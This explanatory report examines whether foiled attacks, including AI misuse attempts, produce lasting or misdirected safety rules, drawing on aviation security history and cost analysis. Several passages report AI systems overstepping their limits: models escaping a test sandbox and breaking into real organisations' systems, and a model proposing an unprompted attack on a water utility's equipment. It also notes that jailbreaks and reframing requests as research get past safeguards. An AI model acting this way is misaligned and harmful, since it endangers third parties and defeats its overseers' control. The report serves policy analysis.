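# Would a Foiled AI Misuse Attempt Produce Lasting but Misdirected Safety Rules?

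## The question and the terms it needs

Governments often write safety rules in response to a particular attack, and some of the best-known rules respond to attacks that failed. In December 2001 Richard Reid, a British man, tried to set off explosives in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. He struggled to light the fuse, and passengers and crew subdued him. Because of that attempt, travellers at US airports took off their shoes at security checkpoints until July 2025. Most failed plots led to no such rule. In *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, the terrorism research consortium START (2017) counted 121 jihadist plots against the country between 1993 and 2017 and classed 82% of them as wholly or partly foiled. In *Nearly 25 years after 9/11, here’s how terrorist attacks transformed airport security*, Yamat (2026) credited three failed plots since 2001 with changing checkpoint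 procedures. The gap between these counts is wide, but they do not yield a rate, because START did not record how governments responded and plots against other targets may have led to rules elsewhere.

Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same issue. People can ask a chatbot for help with an attack. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, but some users get round these safeguards with methods known as jailbreaks. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, from the research centre ICCT (2026), identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. One ended in late August 2026, when Montreal police arrested a teenager they suspected of planning a school attack. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), defence analyst Ryan Brobst predicted that a major AI-enabled attack would make "unpredictable,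 heavy-handed regulations" more likely. He meant a successful attack, and he cited no past case in support. How lawmakers would respond to a failed attack is a separate question.

### Four claims in one question

Anyone who expects a foiled AI misuse attempt to produce lasting but misdirected rules is committed to four claims:

1. Foiled attempts produce rules at all.
2. The rules last.
3. The rules miss their target.
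4. AI would follow the pattern of older fields.

Whether foiled attempts produce rules, whether those rules last, and whether they are misdirected are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. The first is easy to get wrong, since people remember Reid partly because of the shoe rule. A list of famous rules and the plots behind them will always make plots look productive, so the count must also include plots that led to no rules. How long rules last can mostly be settled from dates. Whether they are misdirected is the hardest to settle, because it depends on attacks that did not happen, which nobody can observe directly.

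The argument from older fields to AI is an analogy, and there are reasons to doubt it. A 2026 essay, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, lists conditions that an AI event would have to meet to bring an effective response. One is that people blame AI for the event, which is hard when a model's part in an attack shows up only in a company's records. Another is that they turn against AI development, when the easier reaction to an AI-assisted attack is to buy more AI for defence. The essay calls for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, so it sets a high bar for an "effective" response, and lesser rules could follow from events that fall short of it. But the doubts about blame and about opposition to AI development apply to lesser rules too.

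### Four kinds of event

A foiled attempt is a deliberate attack that failed or was stopped before it did its intended harm. Reid's attempt is one. An attack can do lesser harm and still count as foiled. The man who tried to blow up an airliner near Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 started a fire and burned himself severely, but he did not destroy the aircraft.

A near miss is any event, deliberate or accidental, that could have caused serious harm but did not. A foiled attempt is a deliberate near miss. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was an accidental one. It released some radioactive gas, but *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, lists the harm as too small to measure.

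A demonstration is a test by researchers or officials that shows an attack is possible without carrying it out. In July 2026 the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism published one on AI. According to the broadcaster DW, the group's researchers sent more than 2,300 requests, modelled on real terrorist use, to 27 AI models, and 32% of the requests produced usable information.

A realised disaster is an event that caused serious harm, such as the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, which killed 270 people.

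Other sources define these terms differently, which makes published counts hard to compare. START reserves "foiled" for plots that somebody interrupted and "failed" for plots that went wrong from within, through a mechanical mistake or a change of heart. A plot can be both, as Reid's seems to have been. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) reports 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, a total that includes foiled and failed plots. The Irish Examiner's *Europol report warns of 'new phase' of terrorism hitting EU* (2026) breaks it down into 22 completed attacks, 20 foiled and three failed.

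"Warning shot", a common phrase in AI policy, is even looser. One definition that AI Impacts collected requires a global catastrophe, while OpenAI used the phrase in 2026 for a computer intrusion by its own models. The term "focusing event" avoids this difficulty. It means a sudden, striking event that draws public and official attention to a problem, and an event of any of the four kinds can become one.

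### What a failure reveals about the defences

The borders matter because a rule-maker wants to know which defence worked, and the answer depends on how the attempt ended.

When police stop a plot early, the defence that worked was detecting the people involved. In START's data, surveillance was the main cause of interruption in 36% of foiled plots and an informant in 29%. Of the 114 plots with enough information to judge, 61 came to light while the plotters were still communicating their intent. A plot that ends there is stopped before any checkpoint or product restriction could affect it, so it gives no evidence about either. It may also give little evidence about the plotter's ability. Twelve of those 61 continued to the final step, mostly because undercover officers had supplied inert weapons and waited for the suspect to use them, which establishes intent but not whether the suspect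 could have found a real weapon alone. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, noted that organisations which study federal prosecutions consider the government's claims of foiled plots exaggerated.

A device that fails on board an aircraft shows nearly the opposite. Reid boarded with his explosives, and the metal detectors of 2009 could not detect the plastic explosive carried on board near Christmas, so screening failed in both cases. The passengers survived because the device was faulty or hard to set off, and in Reid's case also because people sitting nearby intervened. Such events expose a gap in screening but don't show how many others will try to use it.

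When an AI company blocks a request, the block shows that a safeguard recognised one request from one user, but not whether the user was serious, had the materials or the skill, or went elsewhere. In the Tech Against Terrorism test, the share of usable answers rose from 32% to 42% when the researchers reframed the same request as research, so a refused user may only need to ask differently or ask another model.

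Foiled attempts are also a skewed sample of all attempts. START found more foiled bombings and more successful armed assaults, and attackers it classed as certain or possible lone wolves had at least some success in 63% of cases. A legislator who learned only from foiled plots would hear too much about bombs and too little about lone attackers with simpler weapons.

### "Lasting" and "misdirected" are independent

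A well-aimed rule targets a step that attackers need, and its burden is proportionate to the risk it removes. A misdirected rule targets a detail of the last event, or the wrong cause, and removes little risk. A misdirected rule is theatrical if its main effect is to be seen; the security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "security theater". A rule is lasting if it stays in force after public attention to the event has ended.

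A rule can last for decades without being misdirected, though people tend to treat the two complaints as one. Two cases from outside security, both in the AI Impacts list, show the difference. After the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef and spilled 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed a law that phased in double hulls for oil tankers. That measure lasted, and it addresses how oil escapes from a damaged ship. Mad cow disease spread because farmers fed cattle on meat-and-bone meal, which has nothing to do with genetic modification. Yet AI Impacts counts the disease among the events that raised European opposition to genetically modified crops and led to a de facto EU moratorium, still in place when it compiled the list in 2023. Both policies lasted, but only the double-hull rule addressed the event that prompted it. AI Impacts warns that it studied some of its examples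 only lightly, so its causal account of the moratorium is suggestive at best, but the distinction between lasting and misdirected rules doesn't depend on that account.

There are therefore four possible outcomes.

| | Well aimed | Misdirected |
|---|---|---|
| **Lasting** | Standing safeguard | Entrenched mistake |
| **Brief** | Lapsed safeguard | Passing mistake |

The worry about AI is that a misdirected rule will last. Losing a useful safeguard can be just as harmful, but it draws less complaint because a rule that no longer exists doesn't inconvenience anyone. A rule can also become misdirected without any change to its text. Attackers may switch to another method or target, which is called displacement, or new equipment may do the rule's work at less cost. When the US government dropped the airport shoe requirement, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem credited newer technology and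 additional layers of screening, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). A judgment about whether a rule is well aimed should therefore say what date it applies to.

### Five stages from event to rule

An attempt must go through five stages to produce a settled rule: disclosure, attention, choice of measure, legal form, and review or removal. The process can stop at any of them.

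Disclosure comes first because officials cannot respond to what they do not know. A cabin full of people saw what Reid did, but with AI, the company that runs the model may be the only witness. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a search through 141,006 past test runs of its Claude models, which found three incidents in which the models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed. The incidents might never have become public if Anthropic had kept quiet, and the law would seldom have required disclosure. Most policy definitions of an AI incident require harm to have occurred, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no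 instrument with a binding duty to report a near miss.

An incident can be publicly known and still get little attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), from the newsletter Digital Spirits, compares the incidents of July 2026 with earlier AI-enabled intrusions. The July incidents drew letters from members of Congress and fifteen state attorneys general within days, while the earlier ones drew almost no official response, even though nine Mexican government agencies lost hundreds of millions of records in one series of attacks. The newsletter attributes the difference to the AI companies themselves, which presented the July events as important. It concedes in a note that the worst of the July incidents also involved a more serious technical feat, and with so few cases it is impossible to tell the two explanations apart.

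The choice of measure often depends on which measures are already available. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* treats this as a separate condition because a crisis tends to favour policies that are ready and look easy. For example, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US checkpoints, was already testing airport body scanners when the 2009 bomb failed, and the failed attack sped up their introduction. Much of the risk of misdirection arises when the measure is chosen, because a measure can be ready without being well aimed.

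Legal form means whether the measure becomes a request, an agency order, a regulation or a statute. It determines who must obey the measure and who can undo it. Shoe removal began as a voluntary request and became compulsory in 2006, nearly five years after Reid's flight and at about the time of a different plot to use liquid explosives. Review or removal is the last stage, and many rules never reach it. A legislature can force a review by adding a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it.

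### Misuse, and systems that overstep

News coverage easily blurs two forms of AI incident. One is AI misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. That was a realised disaster, and the intent was human throughout.

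In the other form, an AI system oversteps by taking harmful or forbidden actions that no person asked for. During internal tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to cut them off from the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". Anthropic's three incidents are less clear cases. Anthropic had told its models to break into a simulated target and said they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic describes this as nearer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims, although one model continued after recognising that a system was real. An overstepping incident has no attacker, so it is an accident rather than a foiled attempt. Whether it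 counts as a near miss or a realised disaster depends on the damage.

The title question concerns misuse, but this report also covers overstepping because overstepping drew officials' attention in the summer of 2026, and any rule that follows will bind the same companies and models. The remedies differ. Against misuse, a company can refuse requests, watch accounts and report suspects to the police, while governments can control the materials an attacker has to buy. Against overstepping, the useful measures are sealed test environments and close monitoring of what models do inside them. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, names both malicious use and loss of control as threats and proposes one reporting system for the two. A shared approach may well work for reporting, but it is riskier for safeguards, since lawmakers alarmed by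 one threat could easily write a rule that does nothing about the other.

Some cases belong to both. Digital Spirits recounts an intrusion into a Mexican water utility that the security firm Dragos investigated. The intruders had no prior plan to reach the equipment that physically runs the waterworks. The Claude model they were using identified those systems as a valuable target without being told to look for them, and proposed a way in. The attempt to reach the equipment failed. A rule about test laboratories would not have applied to anyone involved, though a rule about malicious users would have covered the intruders.

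## How an attack that did no harm reaches lawmakers

Most problems never reach a legislature's agenda, and the best-known explanation of why some do is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Over four years in the late 1970s, Kingdon held 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the US federal government. He concluded that three things happen largely independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists develop proposals (often years before anyone wants them), and the political mood changes with elections, public opinion and lobbying. A "policy window" is a brief chance for advocates to join all three. These advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, often have a proposal first and then look for a problem to attach it to.

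A foiled attack can draw attention to a problem, but it does not provide a proposal or a favourable political mood. Kingdon doubted that even disasters have much effect on their own. In his cases they mattered when they reinforced a worry officials already had, or when several similar events came close together. On this account, an attack without victims should lead to a rule only where people in government were already worried, and the rule will probably be whatever advocates had already prepared.

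In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, concentrated in a place or community, and known to the public and to policymakers at almost the same time. It must also be harmful or reveal "the possibility of potentially greater future harms", so a foiled attack can qualify. But a foiled attack lacks much of what made Birkland's events influential. Oil spills brought organised environmental groups to Washington, while hurricanes, which have no comparable lobby, mostly engaged disaster professionals. After the Lockerbie bombing, the victims' relatives lobbied for stronger aviation security, and Congress passed a law in 1990. An attack that injured nobody leaves no bereaved families to testify, so some other group has to take up the cause, and it will often be the agency or company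 whose work the attack concerned.

### Relief or alarm

Whether anyone takes up a foiled attack depends partly on how people interpret a narrow escape. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both quite differently from the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer without necessarily thinking failure was less likely, which suggests that a briefing on the probabilities would not have changed their minds.

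According to Newswise's summary of a 2011 study co-written by Matthew Cronin, members of the public and even specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters bought less flood insurance after a near miss, and some bought none. Both groups were also less willing to evacuate ahead of a hurricane.

How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with scenarios about a household facing a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and a deep-water oil well. People took more risk after an event they saw as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. Richard Reid's failure to light his fuse can be read either way, as passengers and crew dealing with him or as luck saving the aircraft.

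It is less clear how much caution the alarming version produces. *Close encounters* finds that people who see a near miss as alarming prepare more than people who see it as reassuring. But in later hurricane experiments by Dillon's group, people whose earlier escape had left no damage prepared less than people with no such history or people whose earlier storm had left visible harm. So a frightening account of a near miss may mainly cancel the false comfort, without making people more careful than if there had been no near miss.

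The closest experimental evidence concerns terrorism. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* combined a field study with two laboratory experiments and found that concern rises after a failed attack and then fades, much as it does after a real disaster. Over time, people also come to think the attack was never very close to succeeding, which partly explains the decline. Worry about the particular kind of attack fades faster than worry about terrorism in general, which each new attempt revives. Dillon-Merrill similarly writes in *The Perception of Terrorist Events to Improve Risk Communication* that seeing a near miss as alarming encourages precautions "at least initially". A failed attack therefore gives advocates only a short time to act on public concern, unless another attempt follows.

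Most of this work comes from one group of researchers, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Dillon cites a 1998 field study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina, which looked at people who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996 before the storm missed them. The needless evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. By contrast, Dolan (2019) reported research suggesting that pilots judge past decisions by how they turned out, and so may learn the wrong lessons from close calls. Design World described records of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010, which suggest that an organisation can correct for this. Staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance.

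Participants in these studies bought insurance, drilled wells or rated managers. None of them voted on a law, so the results are weak evidence of how legislators would behave. A politician who privately feels reassured may still act because voters are frightened.

### When fear spreads, and what governments do with it

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how that fright can grow. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Those who know little rely on what others seem to believe, and doubters keep quiet to avoid looking callous or foolish. Each public expression of alarm makes the next more likely, and activists, journalists or officials can deliberately encourage the process. One of the paper's cases is the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. The scare had no identifiable victims,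 yet the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for food crops within months.

Kuran and Sunstein also examined TWA Flight 800, which exploded off Long Island in July 1996 and killed 230 people. Many people suspected a bomb. President Clinton ordered tighter airport security within days and set up a commission on aviation safety and security under Vice President Al Gore. Investigators later concluded that the probable cause was an explosion of fuel vapour in a tank, so part of the response was to an attack that had not happened. Kuran and Sunstein chose cases in which alarm spread, so they could not say how often a frightening event passes without a cascade.

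In *Pavlovian Policy Responses to Media Feeding Frenzies?* (2002), Martin Lodge and Christopher Hood tested the related complaint that governments legislate by reflex. They studied dangerous-dog laws because critics treat Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 as the standard example of a knee-jerk law. After a series of maulings that spring, Parliament took about two months to pass the act, which banned the breeding and sale of four types of dog. In Germany, after two dogs killed a six-year-old boy in Hamburg in June 2000, the city issued emergency rules within days. If headlines alone drove policy, similar attacks and outcry should have brought similar laws, but Britain passed a single national statute that the criminal courts enforced, while Germany ended up with different rules in each state and a federal restriction on imports. The comparison partly supports the reflex claim, because outcry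 explains the speed of the laws much better than their content, which depended on who held the power to act and what they had already considered.

Both dog cases began with terrible injuries or a death, so we can learn little from them about events without victims. They do show that a hasty rule can last. The British act is still in force, and in 2023 the government added another type of dog to the list.

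### Counting the plots that led nowhere

Stories like these are a poor guide to how often an event produces a rule, partly because investigators look for earlier near misses after a disaster, while near misses that no disaster followed are forgotten. A fair estimate has to start from a list of events compiled without regard to how governments responded.

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, edited such a list. *Terrorism Since 9/11: The American Cases* (2011) collects fifty cases of Islamist extremists who targeted the United States, or seemed to. The casebook does not code the government's response, so matching plots to rules requires the public record. Four plots are associated with a well-known rule: Reid's in 2001, the plan to bring liquid explosives aboard transatlantic flights in 2006, the Christmas Day attempt of 2009, and the bombs hidden in air freight in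 2010. A fifth is the failed car bomb in Times Square in May 2010. The suspect had boarded an airliner before officers arrested him, and the TSA then required airlines to check urgent additions to the no-fly list within two hours instead of 24.

That makes five of fifty. A few of the fifty did kill or injure people, so the share among foiled plots is slightly above one in ten. START's longer list has about 99 wholly or partly foiled plots, and if all five are among them, the share is about one in twenty.

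These figures could be wrong in either direction. Agencies change many procedures without announcing them, and an outsider will count those cases as plots that led to nothing. The total also includes plans that never came near working. Attackers got a device of their own as far as an aircraft, the freight system or a street in only four of the foiled cases: Reid, Detroit, Times Square and the freight bombs. All four led to some American measure. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but the contrast with the rest of the list is large. It also fits the experiments, since people see an arrest at the planning stage as a success for the police but put a device that fizzles down to luck.

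All five responses concerned aviation, including the response to a car bomb. The TSA can order airlines and airports to change their procedures almost at once, without waiting for Congress, and no agency has similar power over city streets or shopping centres. So an agency, rather than lawmakers, responded to most of these plots, at least at first.

### The Manila plot of 1995

But a foiled attack on aircraft does not always produce a rule. On the night of 6 January 1995, a fire broke out in a Manila apartment where plotters were handling chemicals. Police investigating the fire found bomb-making materials and a laptop containing a plan to destroy twelve American airliners over the Pacific within two days. Ramzi Yousef, who had organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, led what is now called the Bojinka plot.

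The previous month Yousef had tested a small bomb on a Philippine Airlines flight to Tokyo, killing a Japanese passenger, Haruki Ikegami. The test was a small completed attack, but the main plan, which might have killed thousands, was foiled.

The lasting American response was a prosecution. Pakistani and American agents caught Yousef in Islamabad in February 1995, and a New York jury convicted him and two others the following year. American carriers tightened security on flights from the region for a time. The plotters had meant to use liquid explosives, but the United States put no permanent limit on liquids in cabin bags until 2006, after British police broke up a similar plan.

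The 1995 plot had no American victims, and so no families to press Congress as the Lockerbie families had. The last major bombing of an American airliner had happened six years earlier. Birkland's definition requires the public to learn of the danger all at once, but the details came out in pieces, first from the Philippine police and then in court. Officials also had Yousef, the ringleader, in custody, which made the story one of good police work. But Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, Yousef's uncle and a partner in the plan, was still free, and he went on to propose the attacks of September 2001 to al-Qaeda.

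The lack of a workable measure is a weaker explanation. Airports had no quick way to screen bottles for explosives in either 1995 or 2006, yet in 2006 governments banned most liquids overnight.

Yousef's trial was under way in New York when TWA Flight 800 exploded in July 1996. His plot against twelve airliners had led to temporary precautions, while an accident mistaken for a bombing led to a presidential commission and new federal money for explosives-detection machines. The two events differ in location as well as death toll, since one happened within sight of Long Island and the other in Manila. But together they suggest that a government responds more strongly to a disaster than to evidence of a planned attack.

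### From one country's alarm to an agreement between countries

Of the twelve warning events that AI Impacts collected, two did no measurable harm: the Three Mile Island accident and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which became public in 1997. Both contributed to lasting policies. Three Mile Island reinforced a tightening of nuclear regulation that had already begun, as Kingdon would expect. AI Impacts lists Dolly and mad cow disease as sources of European opposition to genetically modified crops, but rates Dolly's relevance to those crops as low. Because the list includes only events that activists used, it is evidence that a harmless event can have lasting effects, but not of how often this happens.

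International agreements seem to need more than a foiled attack. People who hope that an AI "warning shot" will bring governments together often cite Chernobyl. The reactor exploded in April 1986, fallout crossed Europe, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them. Three Mile Island led to no treaty, though the International Atomic Energy Agency offered voluntary safety reviews. Almost nothing had crossed a border, and the operators and regulators could fix the problems within the United States. Severity is not enough to produce a treaty, since Fukushima in 2011 received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale and governments answered with a non-binding action plan.

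Earlier preparation explains much of the difference. The IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on accident notification and emergency assistance, so negotiators in 1986 had something to build on. The ozone case is closer to an event without victims, because most of the harm still lay ahead when scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible. The UN Environment Programme had been preparing negotiations for years, and the chemical company DuPont expected to sell substitutes.

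### What seems to tip an event into a rule

A recent disaster helps a failed attack reach lawmakers, but not every case fits this pattern. Reid tried to bring down an aircraft three months after the attacks of September 2001, and the 2006 liquids plot came a year after bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system. The Christmas Day attempt, however, changed checkpoints eight years after the last disaster in American aviation security. The psychological evidence may explain why, since general worry about terrorism fades slowly and a new attempt revives it. The Manila plot may have had less effect because the public did not already think of airliners as targets.

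Of the explanations for why some foiled attacks reach lawmakers, a vivid method has the weakest evidence. Observers usually judge an event vivid after they know how the public reacted, so the explanation risks being circular. The Times Square car bomb was frightening and easy to picture, but it led to no rule about vehicles. At most, an event that nobody can picture is less likely to reach them, as with the hidden backdoor that an engineer found in the XZ Utils software in 2024.

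Foiled plots often go unnoticed unless officials announce them. In August 2006 the British and American governments disclosed the liquids plot and imposed new restrictions within hours of each other. But governments heavily publicize the plots they already plan to act on, so the announcement may be a result of the decision to act rather than its cause. A better test came in February 2006, when President Bush described a foiled plan from 2002 to fly an airliner into the tallest building in Los Angeles. No new security rule followed, even though the president himself had announced a vivid threat. By then the plot was four years old, and the government said it had caught the people involved.

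The evidence is broadest for the idea that an attack leads to new rules when a measure is already available. It includes Kingdon's interviews, the nuclear conventions, and the body scanners that the TSA was already testing in 2009. This evidence has a flaw, because a historian can find an earlier proposal for almost any rule. It is more useful to ask which of several available measures a government picks. In 1990 the House of Commons narrowly rejected a national register of dogs, which animal welfare groups had wanted for years. After dogs mauled people the next spring, the register was the most thoroughly debated proposal available, but the government chose a breed ban instead.

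## How to tell a well-aimed rule from a theatrical one

Later results are a poor guide to which of several possible measures was the best response to a foiled attack. Attacks are rare, so a useful rule and a useless one can both go years without a visible failure. Five tests work better, and only the last depends on how often people attack.

1. Hindsight: would the rule have stopped the attempt that prompted it?
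2. Variants: does it also cover the obvious variations on that attempt?
3. Chokepoint: does it act on a step that many different attacks must pass through?
4. Covert testing: does it work when testers secretly try to get past it?
5. Cost: is its burden in proportion to the risk it removes?

### Aim and execution

A rule can easily pass the hindsight test because its maker can copy the last plot, so a failure is more informative than a pass. In August 2006, days after British police broke up the liquid explosives plot, Schneier pointed out in *Last Week's Terrorism Arrests* that the checkpoint measures added since September 2001 had played no part in the arrests and would not have stopped the plotters. The result can also depend on which part of an event a rule addresses. The faster no-fly checks that followed the Times Square car bomb would not have stopped the bomb, but they might have kept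 the suspect off the airliner he later boarded.

Schneier's main complaint was that a rule against one tactic "simply forces the terrorists to make a minor modification in their plans". But such a rule may still help, because the modified attack may be less likely to work. Stewart and Mueller (2011), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, suggested that screening for metal had led the Detroit bomber of 2009 to use a less reliable way of setting off his explosive. The device failed, so metal detectors may have helped foil the attack even though they did not detect it.

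Requiring reinforced cockpit doors is a good example of a rule that acts on a chokepoint, because anyone who wants to fly a hijacked airliner has to get into the cockpit, whatever weapon they carry. In earlier work, Stewart and Mueller had found the doors very cost-effective, unlike the US air marshal service, which cost over $1 billion a year. But a chokepoint covers only one class of attack. The doors don't stop bombs, and in March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain before crashing the aircraft, killing 150 people. Schneier preferred to go after the plotters through intelligence and investigation, since most plots require people to talk to each other. That works less well against someone acting alone.

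Covert testing, in which an inspector carries a forbidden item to a checkpoint unannounced, shows whether a rule works in practice because it tests the staff as well as the machines. The TSA runs both laboratory and covert tests, and outside inspectors run covert tests too, according to TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), the regulation that formally authorised airport body scanners. Covert test results usually stay secret, though leaked ones from US checkpoints have been poor. Testers know the defences better than most attackers do, so their success rate may exaggerate the danger, and they cannot count the attackers who stayed away. If a rule acts on the right step but fails because staff carry it out badly, the remedy is better training or equipment, not repeal.

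### The break-even probability

Nobody knows how likely the next attack is, which makes it hard to say whether a rule is worth its cost. Analysts get round this by calculating how likely an attack would have to be for the rule to pay for itself. That figure is the break-even probability, p*:

p* = C / (L × r)

C is the yearly cost of the rule, L is the loss from one successful attack, and r is the share of that risk the rule removes. If p is the yearly chance of an attack that would otherwise succeed, the rule saves p × L × r a year on average. Setting that equal to C and solving for p gives the break-even chance, p* = C / (L × r). Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher than p* should favour the rule, and should oppose it if they think the chance is lower. When p* is greater than 1, it is a number of attacks a year rather than a probability.

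Take shoe removal, with inputs that are illustrative and not measured. Suppose that US checkpoints screen 900 million passengers a year and that each spends 20 seconds taking off shoes and putting them back on. That is 18 billion seconds, or 5 million hours. At $50 an hour, C is $250 million. (TSA valued a delay of 150 seconds at $1.88, or about $45 an hour, so $50 is a reasonable figure.) Suppose also that a successful attack costs $5 billion and that the rule stops a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Then:

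p* = $250 million / ($5 billion × 0.1) = 0.5 a year

The rule would therefore be worth its cost only if, without it, shoe bombers would succeed at least once every two years. That threshold depends heavily on the share of these attacks the rule would stop. If it stopped half, the threshold would fall to one every ten years.

### When attackers switch method

This calculation assumes that bombers who cannot use their shoes give up. If 80% of them instead switch to another method that works just as well and does as much damage, the rule prevents only a fifth as much harm. In that case, r falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and p* rises to 2.5 attacks a year.

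Replacement attacks may do more or less damage than the original kind. If d is the share of attackers who switch and M is the loss from a replacement attack, the formula becomes:

p* = C / (r × (L − d × M))

If 80% of attackers switch to attacks that do half the damage, p* is about 0.83 a year. If the replacement attacks instead cost $6.25 billion each, the rule saves nothing, however many attacks there are.

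The best-known evidence on displacement concerns the metal detectors that airports installed in 1973. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their model allowed the number of attacks of each type to depend on the earlier numbers of every type, and they tested whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. After the detectors were installed, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations rose. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced sieges but increased assassinations in the long run.

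Later work broadly supports this. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that new hijacking attempts became less likely once airports had metal detectors and police at checkpoints. *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings*, a US Justice Department summary on CrimeSolutions, describes a 2006 review that pooled five studies of tighter airport security. The review found about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds, with no statistically significant change in the total. Taken at face value, this means attackers replaced every hijacking they gave up, so an 80% switching rate is not an extreme assumption.

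These findings are uncertain, partly because four of the five studies used data that ended in 1988. Clauset, Heger and colleagues argued in *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism* (2010) that armed groups also change their methods because of rivalry with other groups, public opinion and political events, so a shift after a new security measure may have another cause. Public Safety Canada noted in its summary of the same review that there are hardly any high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. Counting attacks also treats them all as equally harmful. Most hijackings before 2001 ended without deaths, so replacing them with assassinations could have increased deaths. Since the 2001 attacks, preventing a hijacking has seemed far more valuable.

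TSA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (2011), which the government declassified in 2024, acknowledged that scanners could lead attackers to choose another method. Yet the break-even analysis that TSA published in 2016 made no deduction for this. When members of the public raised it, TSA replied that the existence of other targets did not relieve it of its duty to protect air travel. That fairly describes one agency's job, but a government is responsible for all the targets and should count the attacks that move elsewhere.

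### Two calculations for body scanners

Stewart and Mueller applied the formula to body scanners while TSA was still installing them. They put the cost, C, at $1.2 billion a year for 1,800 machines and the staff to run them. For the loss, L, they used a range from $2 billion, roughly the value US officials place on 300 lives, to $50 billion. They based the upper figure on 0.3% of national income, the low end of estimates of the economic damage from September 2001.

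To estimate r, they assigned a probability to each stage of a suicide bomber's plot. They gave the bomber a 90% chance of getting past each of ten existing layers of security, such as intelligence work and checkpoint staff. They then assumed a 50% chance that passengers and crew would fail to intervene, a 75% chance that the bomb would explode, and a 75% chance that the explosion would destroy the aircraft. Together these give a 9.8% chance of success. They assumed that scanners would halve the bomber's chances at three stages (boarding, detonating the bomb and carrying enough explosive), which cut the chance of success to 1.2%. The difference is 8.6 percentage points, and they used a range of 5% to 10% for r.

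With average values of $26 billion and 7.5%, the break-even probability is 61.5% a year, or more than one attack every two years. To be 90% sure the scanners were worth their cost, the government would have to expect roughly 1.6 to 3.3 attacks a year. Only attacks that start at US airports count towards these totals. Reid and the Detroit bomber both boarded abroad, so scanners at US checkpoints would not have stopped either.

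Stewart and Mueller describe the 61.5% as the chance of an otherwise successful attack, but their r is a share of all plots, including the roughly nine in ten that they estimate would fail without scanners. Of the plots that would otherwise succeed, their scanners stop nearly 90% (8.6 out of every 9.8). Using that share for r lowers p* to about 5% a year, or one attack every 19 years. The figures differ only because the first counts all plots and the second counts only those that would otherwise succeed.

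In 2016, after a court ordered it to seek public comment on the scanners, TSA estimated that 793 machines cost $205 million a year. It counted only the direct losses from an attack, meaning the people on board, the aircraft and the emergency response, which ranged from $1.1 billion for a small Boeing 737 to $4.8 billion for an Airbus A380. To break even, the scanners had to prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years. This is a rate of attacks prevented, so it equals the break-even probability only if scanners stop every attack, and TSA keeps its data on their effectiveness secret.

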